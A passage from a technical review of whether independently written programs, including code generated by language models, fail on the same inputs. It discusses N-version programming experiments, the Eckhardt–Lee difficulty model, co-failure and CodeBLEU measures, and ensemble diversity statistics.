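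Zou and colleagues found signs that the value of breadth depends on the task. Autoresearch ranked first on tasks where small changes often helped and sixth where they rarely did. The researchers therefore built an agent that starts like Autoresearch and splits into several branches when it stops making progress. Its average improvement was 0.208, compared with 0.193 for the best of the original six agents. They divided the tasks into the two groups only after seeing the results and tested the new agent on the same 18 tasks, so the explanation still needs testing on new tasks.

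The MLE-bench experiment and the May study are compatible if a search needs some variety to escape a dead end but gains little from more. Neither study tested this directly. A direct test would have to set diversity at several levels while keeping the model and tasks the same.

### Success of the best of k

Best-of-k success measures coverage, the share of problems that at least one of k candidates solves. For two candidates, it equals one minus the double-fault rate, which is the share of problems that both fail to solve. That rate depends on how often each candidate fails and how much their failures overlap.

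The invented pairs below each face ten problems, and the fifth column gives the independence baseline.

| Pair | First fails | Second fails | Both fail | Expected if independent | Best-of-two success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two strong candidates | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 80% |
| Two middling candidates | 4 | 5 | 2 | 2.0 | 80% |
| Two weak candidates | 6 | 6 | 2 | 3.6 | 80% |

All three pairs have the same best-of-two success. The strong candidates fail on exactly the same problems, so adding the second solves no more of them. The middling candidates fail independently, and the weak ones fail together less often than expected by chance. If both strong candidates solved the same additional problem, their best-of-two success would rise to 90 per cent, but they would still fail on exactly the same problems as each other.

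Pass@k also discards information about which tests a program fails, because a program counts as correct only if it passes all of them. Suppose one program fails only on an empty list and another only on a very long one. Their failures don't overlap, but pass@2 for the pair is 0, the same as for two copies of one broken program. A 1-out-of-2 system made from the first two programs would pass every test if a checker could identify the correct output each time.

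Programming problems come with tests that can help identify correct programs. Wang and colleagues used the few public tests supplied with each problem to discard bad programs, and PlanSearch with Claude 3.5 Sonnet then reached 77.1 per cent on LiveCodeBench with 20 submissions instead of 200. An office choosing a migration plan has no such tests, so a correct plan among 200 helps only if a critic picks it out. A method that produces one correct answer among many wrong ones would do badly under majority voting, which needs more than one correct candidate.

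A diversity score that correlates with best-of-k success may reflect the candidates' accuracy, the overlap of their failures, or both. Telling these apart requires the candidates' failure vectors.

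## Independently written programs that failed on the same inputs

Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately by different people also fail independently. They ran 27 such programs on the same million tests and recorded each program's passes and failures as a failure vector.

Students in senior and graduate computer science classes wrote the programs, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. All worked from the same specification for part of an imaginary missile defence system. Each program receives up to 100 radar points, checks 15 geometrical conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. An earlier experiment had exposed ambiguities in the specification, so Knight and Leveson rewrote it before using it.

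All the students used Pascal, but they chose their own algorithms. They could consult reference books but not one another. Each finished program had to pass 200 random tests. The tests were different for each program, because a common set could have removed the same fault from every program. The researchers then ran the programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already gone through several million tests.

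The programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed together. If failures were independent, the chance of this on any one input would be

P(two or more fail) = 1 − P(none fails) − P(exactly one fails)

Both probabilities on the right can be calculated from the programs' individual failure rates. For instance, P(none fails) is the product of the 27 success rates. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post, puts the expected number of joint failures at 127 per million inputs, so they were about ten times as common as would be expected if the programs failed independently. The observed number was 100 standard deviations above the expected number, and Knight and Leveson needed only 2.33 to reject independence with 99 per cent confidence.

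In some pairs, one program failed on almost every input that the other failed on. One Virginia program failed 323 times and one Irvine program 936 times. If their failures were independent, they would share about 0.3 failures (323 × 936 / 1,000,000). Instead, the Irvine program failed on all 323 inputs that the Virginia program failed on.

### Shared mistakes and shared trouble spots

Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults in the code, and about half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, some programmers tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of zero, forgetting that an angle of 180 degrees also means a straight line. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent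 in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the task required.

Programs can also fail on the same input without containing the same mistake. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found apparently different errors that caused correlated failures, and concluded that some special inputs cause trouble in several parts of the solution. For example, if three radar points lie exactly on a line, one program might misjudge the angle between them, while another might divide by zero when trying to draw a circle through them. The same input triggers both mistakes, though they are in unrelated parts of the code. *Software reliability experiments data analysis and investigation*, which studied 20 programs from another experiment, also links coincident failures to both related and unrelated errors. Finding different mistakes in two candidates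 is therefore weak evidence that they will fail on different inputs.

### Criticism and later experiments

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who helped invent N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that Knight and Leveson had tested careless programming instead of the real method. They criticised the small problem, short acceptance test and use of a class assignment. They also cited their own experiment, in which six teams wrote flight-control software in six languages. Testing removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of faults was identical.

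In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA researchers had counted faults instead of joint failures and had never tested independence. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms, which left the programs little room to differ. Comparing such similar programs would miss any fault they all shared. As for experience, an Irvine participant who had programmed professionally for more than ten years wrote a program that shared failures with one by a Virginia student who had no professional experience.

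A larger experiment, reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, supports the reply. NASA and four universities produced 20 programs with a method close to UCLA's and ran them on 921,000 inputs. The research team, which included John Kelly, one of the critics, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

Redundancy can still help when programs do not fail independently. In Knight and Leveson's data, a majority vote of three programs failed at an average rate of 0.00004, about 17 times less often than a single program, which failed at a rate of 0.0007. Assuming independence, the individual failure rates would imply a rate of about 0.000001 for the vote, which underestimates the actual rate by a factor of about 40.

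Later experiments found fewer coincident failures. Almeida and colleagues cite a 2005 experiment by Cai, Lyu and Vouk in which better training, a stable specification and a cleaner development process drastically reduced them. This is good for users, but it doesn't establish that the programs fail independently, because better programs would also have fewer joint failures by chance. If every program's failure rate falls to a tenth, the number of joint failures expected if failures were independent falls to about a hundredth.

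Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with language models that use coding tools. They gave the original specification to 23 models and asked each for three programs, one each in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance test, and 27 of those never failed in a million further tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

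Many of the faulty programs made the same geometric mistake. To find the smallest circle that contains three points, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Even among 146 pairs of failing programs written in different languages, 81 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Ron and colleagues recommend voting anyway, partly because the majority never failed in 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups of three. However, 10,296 of those 11,844 groups contain at least two of the 27 flawless programs, which would outvote any third program. Of the 7,000 possible groups with fewer than two flawless programs, 1,548 never failed. The number of failure-free groups therefore mostly reflects the quality of individual programs and is little evidence of whether their failures differ.

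### Why separate authors fail together

David Eckhardt of NASA and L. D. Lee showed in 1985 that independently written programs fail independently only under an unlikely condition. The difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), is the chance that x causes a failure in a program drawn at random from all those a given development process might produce.

Now draw two programs separately. On a fixed input, neither program's result affects the other's, so the chance that both fail is θ(x)². The chance that both fail on a randomly chosen input is the average of this quantity, E[θ²]. If m is the average difficulty, the variance of difficulty is

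Var(θ) = E[(θ − m)²] = E[θ²] − 2m × E[θ] + m² = E[θ²] − m²

because E[θ] = m. Rearranging gives the Eckhardt–Lee result:

P(both fail) = m² + Var(θ)

If the two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail on the same input would be m² alone, without the variance term. A variance cannot be negative, so two programs from the same process fail together at least as often, on average, as independence predicts. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally hard.

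Suppose 10 per cent of inputs each have a failure chance of 0.1 and the rest have none. A single program then fails on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of all inputs. Squaring this gives 0.0001, but the true rate of joint failure is 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001, ten times higher. The reason is that one program's failure reveals that the input is among the hard ones, which raises the other program's chance of failing from 0.01 to 0.1. The gap depends on how concentrated the difficulty is:

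| Share of inputs that are hard | Failure chance on those inputs | One program fails | Variance of difficulty | Both programs fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0009 | 0.001 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.01 |

In the last row, the second program adds no protection, even though its author never met the first program's author.

The model describes the average over random pairs of programs, so the programs in a particular pair can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Finding such a pair requires testing. The model does not explain why an input is hard.

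### Programs from two different processes

Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to programs from two processes, A and B, which might use different languages or algorithms. An input now has two difficulties, one for each process, and the chance that both programs fail is

P(both fail) = m_A × m_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one process tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easier for the other. In the earlier example, 10 per cent of inputs were hard. If each process has that share of hard inputs and they are the same inputs for both, the covariance is 0.0009 and joint failure is still 0.001. If only 1 per cent of all inputs are hard for both, joint failure is 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, as independence predicts. If the hard inputs don't overlap at all, the covariance is −0.0001 and the programs never fail together.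 Programs from two different processes can therefore fail together less often than independence predicts, which is impossible on average for programs from a single process.

Mixing processes also has a modest but guaranteed benefit. A pair with one program from A and one from B fails together no more often than the average of the rates for two programs from A and two from B. This is because, for any two numbers a and b, the product ab is at most the average of a² and b², and here a and b are an input's difficulties for the two processes. But if A is much better than B, a mixed pair can still fail together more often than two programs from A.

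### People and language models

Almeida and colleagues applied both models to programs for three competition problems. The first, "3n+1", concerns the length of a number sequence, and the other two, "Factovisors" and "Factors and Factorials", concern factorials. Fourteen language models wrote programs in C, C++, Java and Pascal. The human programs came from an online competition archive that predates the routine use of language models. After excluding programs that failed every test, the researchers had 935 to 15,295 human programs and 6,385 to 17,852 language-model programs per problem.

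They measured the value of the second program in a 1-out-of-2 system by the reliability improvement ratio:

R = (average failure rate of one program) ÷ (average failure rate of a pair)

In the worked example, where 10 per cent of inputs are hard, the ratio is 0.01/0.001 = 10. If the programs failed independently, the ratio would be 100, because under independence it equals one divided by the failure rate of a single program.

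To study more reliable programs, the researchers gradually discarded the worst ones and recalculated the ratio. The table gives results at particular average failure rates.

| Problem and average failure rate | Two human programs | Two model programs | One of each | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1, 0.0001 | 168 | 3,345 | 6,342 | 10,000 |
| Factovisors, 0.00001 | 212 | 119 | 407 | 100,000 |

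Two programs from the same source always failed together more often than independent programs would, as the Eckhardt–Lee result requires. Taking one program from each source usually did better than taking both from the same source. It also did better than drawing both from a single mixed pool, which gave a ratio of 561 on 3n+1. In some of the 3n+1 pools, pairs of one human-written and one model-written program failed together less often than independent programs would, so the covariance was negative.

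The difficulty of individual tests helps explain the gain. On 3n+1, human programs failed about 43 per cent of the time on 3,725 of the 5,000 tests, while programs from commercial models failed on those tests about 2.5 per cent of the time. Programs from the smaller open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also failed often on those 3,725 tests. Using both human and machine authors therefore doesn't guarantee that different tests will be difficult for each. On Factors and Factorials, the models' programs failed widely on tests that were fairly easy for people, perhaps because their output didn't match the required format exactly.

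Pairing different programming languages also helped in many cases. Pairs of human-written programs in C and C++, which are closely related languages, gained little, while pairs such as C++ and Java gained more. On 3n+1, at a failure rate of 0.00005, the model-written C++ and Java pair had a ratio of 44,378, more than twice the 20,000 that independence would give. The human-written pair had a ratio of 193. On Factovisors, at a failure rate of 0.0001, the human-written C++ and Java pair did better, with a ratio of 817 against 349 for the models. Pascal was often left out of the comparison because the models wrote too few good programs in it.

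Raising the sampling temperature made pairs of model programs fail together less often on two of the problems. The ratio peaked at the highest temperature, at 3.5 on 3n+1 and 4.7 on Factovisors. Temperature made no difference when a model program was paired with a human one, and the ratio on 3n+1 stayed at about 2.3. Almeida and colleagues attribute this to a fundamental difference between human and model failures. A simpler explanation is that a human program fails about 43 per cent of the time on the hard tests. At any temperature, it would also fail on about 43 per cent of the hard tests that the model program fails, which gives a ratio of 1/0.43, or 2.3.

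### Ratios at the extreme tail

Almeida and colleagues warn against trusting the ratios for the most reliable programs, because a single kind of fault can dominate when few faulty programs remain. The largest human-with-model ratio, 2.9 million, came from pairing human-written programs with programs from open-weight models on the 3n+1 problem. The researchers call this ratio deceptive and attribute the pair's reliability almost entirely to the human program.

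The size of the pool can also determine the ratio. Suppose a pool contains N programs, nearly all of them perfect, and no test defeats more than one. Each test that defeats a program then has a difficulty of 1/N. Two random draws fail together only if they pick the same faulty program twice, so the ratio is N. The published counts fit this almost exactly:

| Pool | Perfect programs | Improvement ratio |
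|---|---|---|
| Factors and Factorials, people | 2,091 | 2,093 |
| Factors and Factorials, models | 1,205 | 1,206 |
| Factors and Factorials, people using C | 896 | 897 |
| Factors and Factorials, models using C | 383 | 384 |
| 3n+1, models using C++ | 3,848 | 3,850 |

The first two ratios seem to show only that the human pool contained more perfect programs, though Almeida and colleagues present them as evidence that human programs are more diverse at this level of reliability. The ratio also halves if the last two faulty programs fail on the same tests. That would explain why human C++ programs on 3n+1 had a ratio of 1,427 with 2,853 perfect programs in the pool.

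More testing cannot easily solve this problem. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at the reliability that life-critical systems need. The comparisons at higher failure rates are more trustworthy because they are based on more failures.

### Separate authors and visible differences

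Keeping programmers apart prevents them from copying one another's mistakes, but neither separation nor visible differences between their programs change which inputs are hard. Knight and Leveson judged that their 27 programs, which ranged from 327 to 1,004 lines, differed widely in structure, algorithms and data structures. Nogueira and colleagues likewise found that programs written by different language models could differ in structure and still fail on the same tests far more often than they would if their failures were independent.

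The same reasoning applies to plans if we define a scenario's difficulty as the chance that a plan from a given proposer fails in it. A corrupt database has a difficulty of 1 for any proposer whose plans always begin by copying the database. If a proposer must rebuild the records from last month's backup, its plans might work in that scenario, but they would probably fail if staff needed this week's entries.

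Different scenarios are hard for these two proposers, which is the condition for a negative covariance. Checking for it requires running many plans from both proposers through the same scenarios. The program studies had between 99 and a million tests, and the office example has six scenarios.

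## Structural difference and shared failures in code written by language models

Nogueira and colleagues compared the structure of programs written by language models, then checked how often those programs failed the same tests. Twelve models attempted 224 competition problems in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust. The researchers used three prompting strategies: a plain instruction, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. Each model wrote five programs for every combination of problem, language and strategy, 201,600 in total.

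The problems came from a pool of 1,651. The researchers removed 824 as too difficult, 342 as too easy, 255 because their reference solutions were short, and 6 because they allowed more than one valid output. They gave each remaining problem ten ordinary tests and an average of 20.6 edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size. To check the tests, they planted small bugs in human-written solutions, and the tests caught 86 per cent of the bugs.

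The analysis included only programs that passed three basic tests. About 41 per cent of the programs failed this screen, 40 per cent passed every test, and 19 per cent passed the screen but failed at least one other test. Only the last group is useful for studying shared failures, because the programs that passed every test had no failures to compare.

### CodeBLEU

The structural comparison uses CodeBLEU, which Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, designed for grading a model's program against a correct reference program. With the weights that Nogueira and colleagues use,

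CodeBLEU = 0.1 × BLEU + 0.1 × weighted BLEU + 0.4 × syntax match + 0.4 × data-flow match

BLEU measures shared word sequences, as in self-BLEU. The weighted version counts a programming keyword such as "return" five times as heavily as other words. The syntax match ignores names and measures the share of the reference's syntax subtrees that also occur in the candidate. The data-flow match does the same for links between variables, which record where each variable's value comes from.

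Ren and colleagues illustrate the last part with two functions meant to compute the mean of a list. They differ only in whether the final line returns x or y, so one is wrong. BLEU is 95 out of 100 and the syntax match is 100, but the data flow differs. This is like changing "all" to "ten" in the office plan. In another example, the candidate has a wrong data type, an undeclared variable and a missing bracket. Its four scores are 75.4, 74.9, 61.9 and 66.7, which combine to 66.5.

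Little evidence supports the choice of weights. Ren and colleagues tried seven sets of weights and compared the results with quality ratings from ten programmers on three tasks. The correlations were 0.975 to 0.981 for the recommended set and 0.970 to 0.979 for equal weights. Each correlation was computed from the average scores of only three or four systems. The programmers also rated how good a program was, not how much two programs differed.

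CodeBLEU also requires one program to be the reference, so the score for two candidates can depend on which one is chosen. *Out of the BLEU* (2022) gives formulas in which both structural matches divide by the reference's count. If all ten subtrees of a short program occur among the twenty of a longer one, the syntax match is 1 with the short program as the reference and 0.5 with the long one. Averaging the two directions would give a single score for the pair.

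On this measure, C++ programs from the same model had an average similarity of 0.76, compared with 0.55 for programs from different models. The other languages had similar gaps. Programs written with the same prompting strategy were only 0.02 to 0.03 more similar than programs written with different ones. Similarity among programs from a single model ranged from 0.67 for Qwen2.5 to 0.88 for Gemma 3, with no clear relationship to model size.

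Nogueira and colleagues conclude that the models differ largely at the surface, because the gap between them was widest in the two word-sequence scores. But these scores together make up only a fifth of CodeBLEU. Even a gap of 0.5 in both would account for only 0.10 of the 0.21 gap in C++, and the rest would have to come from syntax and data flow.

### The co-failure score

The behavioural comparison uses the co-failure score already calculated for the office plans. This score is the number of standard deviations by which shared failures exceed the independence baseline.

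The baseline and standard deviation come from the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. Suppose one program fails three of ten tests, and another fails the same three and two more. If the second program's five failures were a random draw from the ten tests, the expected overlap would be 3 × 5 / 10 = 1.5. The variance would be 3 × 5 × 7 × 5 / (100 × 9) = 0.583 and the standard deviation 0.764. The observed overlap is 3, so the score is (3 − 1.5) / 0.764 = 1.96.

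That is close to the study's average of 2.04 on ordinary tests. For each problem, Nogueira and colleagues also calculated the share of pairs whose overlap was significantly greater, at the 5 per cent level, than expected under independence. This share averaged 65.9 per cent. On edge cases, the mean score rose to 3.39 and the average share of significant pairs to 71.8 per cent. The researchers conclude that failures become more aligned on difficult inputs.

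However, much of the rise in the score comes from the number of tests. For T tests, the score equals √(T − 1) times phi, the ordinary correlation between the two failure vectors, so the same correlation produces a higher score when there are more tests. Phi is 1 for identical vectors, so the highest possible score on ten tests is 3, whether the two programs share one failure or nine.

| | Ordinary tests | Edge cases |
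|---|---|---|
| Tests per problem | 10 | 20.6 on average |
| Mean co-failure score | 2.04 | 3.39 |
| Highest possible score | 3.0 | about 4.4 |
| Approximate correlation | 0.68 | 0.77 |

If the correlation had stayed at 0.68, the score on edge cases would still have been about 3.0. The remaining increase is modest and might not exist. If the three screening tests were among the ten ordinary ones, only seven were left for scoring, and a mean of 2.04 would correspond to a correlation of 0.83. Having more tests also makes it easier for a pair to reach statistical significance.

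Significance is hard to judge on so few tests. In the worked example, five tests drawn at random would include all three of the first program's failures one time in twelve, so a score of 1.96 isn't significant at the 5 per cent level by an exact count. If two programs each fail only one test and it is the same test, they score the maximum of 3, although this would happen by chance one time in ten.

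### Voting and redundancy effectiveness

Nogueira and colleagues also measured how much a majority vote gained from combining three or five programs. They define reliability by the tests a version or a vote passes, and compare the gain with what independent failures would have allowed:

redundancy effectiveness = (reliability of the vote − average reliability of one version) ÷ (reliability of an independent vote − average reliability of one version)

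Suppose three programs each pass 80 per cent of the tests. If their failures were independent, at least two of the three would pass a given test with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³ = 0.896. If the actual vote passes 84 per cent, voting has gained 4 of the 9.6 percentage points expected under independence, so its redundancy effectiveness is 0.42. The value is 0 if voting gained nothing and negative if it made results worse, which can happen when most of the programs fail the same tests and outvote the one that passes.

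In the study, the average version had a reliability of 0.88. Voting raised this to 0.90 with three versions and 0.91 with five. Redundancy effectiveness was 0.43 with three versions and 0.44 with five, but fell to 0.27 and 0.24 when all the versions came from one model.

Applying the formula to the overall averages does not reproduce these figures. Three independent versions with a reliability of 0.88 would reach 0.96, a gain of 0.08. A gain of 0.02 would therefore give a ratio of 0.25, which rounding could raise to 0.37 at most. The published values are probably averages of the ratio over separate problems or groups of programs. On an easy problem, where independence would add little, a small gain can yield a high ratio.

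Measured by effectiveness, which adjusts for the quality of a group's members, all twelve models gained more from being combined with other models than with more of their own programs. Absolute reliability was higher when the votes were among programs from the same model, at 0.92 with three versions and 0.94 with five, compared with 0.90 and 0.91 for mixed groups. But strong models had more programs that passed the screen, so they supplied more of the single-model groups.

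Groups drawn from the best pairing, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, had a reliability of 0.97, while the best single model, GPT-OSS, had 0.98 alone. A weaker partner can lower the vote's reliability even if its failures are partly different. If the best proposer is already known, using it alone may therefore work better, unless a critic can identify when the weaker proposer is right.

### Structural similarity compared with shared failures

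The same changes matter most in the structural and behavioural results. The table shows the results for programs that differed in model, language or prompting strategy.

| What differs | Structural similarity in C++ | Change in co-failure score | Redundancy effectiveness, three versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.76 to 0.55 | −0.36 | 0.27 to 0.44 |
| Language | – | – | 0.37 to 0.44 |
| Prompting strategy | 0.02 to 0.03 lower | −0.03 | 0.41 to 0.44 |

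Changing the model clearly affected both structure and failures, while changing the prompt had almost no effect on either. Structural similarity therefore gives some information about shared failures. But failures were still not independent when similarity was low. All pairs together averaged 2.04, and pairs from different models scored 0.36 lower than pairs from the same model, so pairs from different models must have averaged at least 1.68.

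These are averages over groups. Nogueira and colleagues do not report whether CodeBLEU correlates with the co-failure score across individual pairs, so the study does not show whether the two least similar programs in a batch are also the least likely to fail together. Someone could look for a correlation in their released dataset, which includes the pairwise similarity results.

A correlation between structural similarity and shared failures across pairs of models could also reflect ability. Stronger models were less similar to other models in both the structure of their programs and their failures, and weak models resembled one another in both. Perhaps strong models avoid simple errors and also write less generic code. Structure could then appear to predict failures without adding any information beyond the models' accuracy.

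The two averages also describe different sets of programs. The structural comparison covers all programs that passed the screen, about two thirds of which were perfect. The co-failure score covers only programs with at least one failure. Two strong models might write very different correct solutions but make the same mistake when they go wrong, and the average CodeBLEU score would mostly reflect the correct solutions.

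Although the three prompting strategies had a minor effect, more specific prompts might still vary a proposer's mistakes. The strategies were general instructions, and none told the model to use a particular algorithm or avoid a particular assumption. For the office migration, asking a proposer to be unconventional is a much weaker instruction than telling it to keep the old system running for a week.

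Changing the language had a moderate effect. Pairs of Python programs had a mean co-failure score of 2.34, while pairs of one Python and one Java program scored 1.88. Almeida and colleagues found a much greater benefit on 3n+1, where the reliability improvement ratio for their C++ and Java pairs was about nine times that for two model programs drawn from one pool of all languages. But that comparison comes from the extreme tail, where a few remaining faults largely determine the ratio. Nogueira and colleagues studied partly correct programs on 224 problems, so their smaller effect is the better guide to language changes in general.

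None of their twelve models was among the largest frontier systems, and their stronger models shared fewer failures with others, so newer models might do better. Ron and colleagues repeated the missile-defence experiment with more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They found that using different coding tools reduced shared failures but left many. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 65 per cent failed on exactly the same inputs if the same tool had written both, and 55 per cent if different tools had. Pairs whose failures had no positive correlation were more common across tools, at 32 per cent against 12 per cent for the same tool.

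### Sixteen failure patterns with one root cause

Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 partly correct programs by hand, taken from 15 problems. They chose the three problems with the highest and the three with the lowest average co-failure scores on ordinary tests, did the same for edge cases, and added three from the middle. For problems with more than 50 partly correct programs, they read three from each failure pattern.

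The common fault was easy to see where scores were high. In one problem, many programs repeated a loop K times, for a number K given in the input, although a direct calculation would have produced the answer at once. They all ran out of time on the tests with a large K. Four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs with this fault, and the strongest models wrote none. In another problem, programs reserved too much memory inside a function and crashed on the same inputs.

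Low scores often hid a common cause. In the grid problem described earlier, the 34 partly correct programs had 16 failure patterns between them, but most of the programs ignored the layout. Eleven of the 34 came from the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder model and six from DeepSeek-Coder-v2.

One mistaken approach can produce several failure vectors. In an invented example, two programs decide whether marked cells are connected by counting them, without checking whether they touch. One requires the cells to fill at least half the grid, and the other requires at least as many marked cells as rows.

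| Five-by-five grid | Correct answer | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three marked cells in a line | connected | fails | fails |
| Six marked cells in a block | connected | fails | passes |
| Six marked cells, all apart | not connected | passes | fails |
| Two marked cells, far apart | not connected | passes | passes |

Each program fails two of the four tests, and they share one failure. Independent failures would also give an expected overlap of one (2 × 2 / 4), so their co-failure score is 0. Both programs would need a new method, and each gets some grids right only because its rule happens to give the correct answer.

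Campos (2026), a co-author of the study, calls this an "illusion of diversity" in the talk *Revisiting Software Diversity with LLMs*. The phrase goes a little too far, because a system that can recognise the correct output still benefits from having two programs that fail on different inputs, even if they share a misconception. But this benefit may not carry over to new inputs. With other grids, the two rules might fail together far more often, and the original tests would not have revealed this.

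The description "ignores the layout" also covers many different rules. No single repair would fix all 34 programs, so they might contain several faults under Littlewood and colleagues' repair-based definition. The researchers also concentrated their detailed reading on the extremes and examined the three middle problems only superficially, though they saw a similar pattern there.

Plans could fail from a common cause if they share an assumption, even if each uses it differently. Three migration plans might all assume that the old system will stay available. One relies on it for logins, another for checking totals and the third for restoring lost records. If the old system went down, each plan would fail on a different day, and testing them against a short list of scenarios could make them look complementary.

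### Hard tests and discarded programs

Uneven difficulty distorts the hypergeometric baseline, as it did for the office plans, and can produce a high co-failure score on its own. Suppose four of ten tests are hard, and each of two unrelated programs fails three of those four, chosen at random. They share 2.25 failures on average, compared with a baseline of 0.9. Their average score is (2.25 − 0.9) / 0.7, or 1.93, nearly the mean that Nogueira and colleagues observed.

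Real tests do vary this much. On the Factovisors problem, which Almeida and colleagues studied, programs from commercial models failed at most 5 per cent of the time on 4,128 of the 5,000 tests and more often on the other 872.

A better baseline would use each test's own failure rate, in line with the theory of input difficulty. In the invented example, that rate is 0.75 on the four hard tests and 0 on the rest, so the expected overlap is 4 × 0.75² = 2.25, and the apparent correlation disappears. But if all twelve models made the same mistake on a test, this baseline would treat the test as hard, and would hide the shared habits that someone choosing proposers most wants to find.

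The difference between same-model and different-model pairs is more reliable than the mean score, because both kinds of pair are run on the same tests. The voting results also remain meaningful in practice, whatever caused the versions to fail together.

Screening out weak programs probably raises the average co-failure score, because it removes many programs that fail almost at random. Such programs look diverse because their failures tend to overlap little with those of other programs. Shypula and colleagues found the same problem when broken programs raised embedding diversity. The screen gives a fairer picture of the programs that anyone would consider using.

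The screen also hides some real differences between models, because a program that cannot run never reaches the co-failure comparison. Campos describes a related study of 79,456 faulty programs in which the types of error varied strongly by language and model, and included mistakes as simple as a missing import. To check their results, Nogueira and colleagues varied the number of required tests from one to three, and also tried requiring programs to pass between 10 and 90 per cent of all tests. The number of programs changed, but the main conclusions did not.

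### Choosing models by their past failures

Pairs of models differed far more than pairs of languages or prompts. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest co-failure score, 0.80, and the highest redundancy effectiveness, 0.59 with three versions and 0.69 with five. Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-v2 had the highest co-failure score, 2.40. Nogueira and colleagues suggest building groups from models whose failures overlap least, and Campos lists selection by failures as a next step for this research.

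The two measures agree for GPT-OSS and Gemini, but this is not yet a successful prediction because both come from the same programs and tests. Twelve models form 66 pairs, and the lowest score among 66 will partly reflect luck. A fair trial would be to choose the pair using half of the 224 problems and measure its redundancy effectiveness on the other half. The trial could also include a second pair chosen by CodeBLEU alone, to see whether structure can replace a record of past failures. This comparison is especially useful for plans, because the text of a new proposer's plans can be compared long before there is a record of where they fail.

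## Ten ensemble diversity statistics compared in 2003

Choosing proposers by their past failures requires a number that summarises how their failure vectors relate. In *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003) compared ten such statistics for classifiers, programs that assign each item to a class, such as a tumour to "benign" or "malignant". An ensemble combines the answers of several classifiers, often by majority vote. The ten statistics use only whether each classifier was right or wrong on each item, so they also apply to plans that pass or fail in each scenario.

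### Four statistics for pairs

For two candidates, let a be the number of tests that both pass, b the number that only the first passes, c the number that only the second passes, d the number that both fail, and T the total. Then

Q = (ad − bc) / (ad + bc)

correlation ρ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

disagreement = (b + c) / T

double-fault = d / T

The correlation ρ is the phi behind Nogueira and colleagues' co-failure score. It always has the same sign as Q and is never further from zero. For an ensemble of three or more, each statistic is the average over all pairs. The office plans give these values:

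| | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | 3, 0, 0, 3 | 2, 1, 2, 1 |
| Q | 1 | 0 |
| Correlation ρ | 1 | 0 |
| Disagreement | 0 | 1/2 |
| Double-fault | 1/2 | 1/6 |

All four statistics rate A and C as the more diverse pair. They don't always agree, as two invented pairs with 100 tests each show:

| | a | b | c | d | Q | Disagreement | Double-fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two reliable candidates | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
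| Two unreliable candidates | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Q is 0 for both pairs because the candidates in each pair fail independently. But the unreliable candidates fail together 25 times as often, and they score as more diverse on disagreement. Unlike Q, disagreement and double-fault depend on how often the candidates fail.

Q also reaches its extremes easily. It is 1 whenever one candidate's failures include all of the other's. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the Irvine program failed on all 323 inputs on which the Virginia program failed, and on 613 more. Their Q is 1, the same as for plans A and B, but ρ is only 0.59. If two programs each fail on one input in a million, and those inputs differ, Q is −1, even though they would almost always differ by chance. If one candidate never fails, Q is undefined because the formula gives 0/0.

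### Six statistics for a whole ensemble

The other six statistics are calculated from f, the number of members that fail a given test. For the three office plans, f is 3, 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0 across the six scenarios. In the table below, L is the number of members and q is their average failure rate, here 4/9.

| Statistic | Calculation | More diverse when | Plans A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy measure | Average of min(f, L − f), divided by L/2 rounded down | higher | 0.50 |
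| Kohavi–Wolpert variance | Average of f(L − f) / L² | higher | 0.11 |
| Interrater agreement κ | 1 − disagreement / [2q(1 − q)] | lower | 0.33 |
| Difficulty θ | Variance of the share of members that pass | lower | 0.14 |
| Generalised diversity | 1 − p(2) / p(1) | higher | 0.38 |
| Coincident failure diversity | Average of (L − f) / (L − 1) over tests that at least one member fails | higher | 0.50 |

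The entropy measure gives the size of the minority on a typical test and, despite its name, contains no logarithm. The Kohavi–Wolpert variance is the average disagreement multiplied by (L − 1)/(2L). κ compares disagreement with the amount expected by chance at the same average failure rate.

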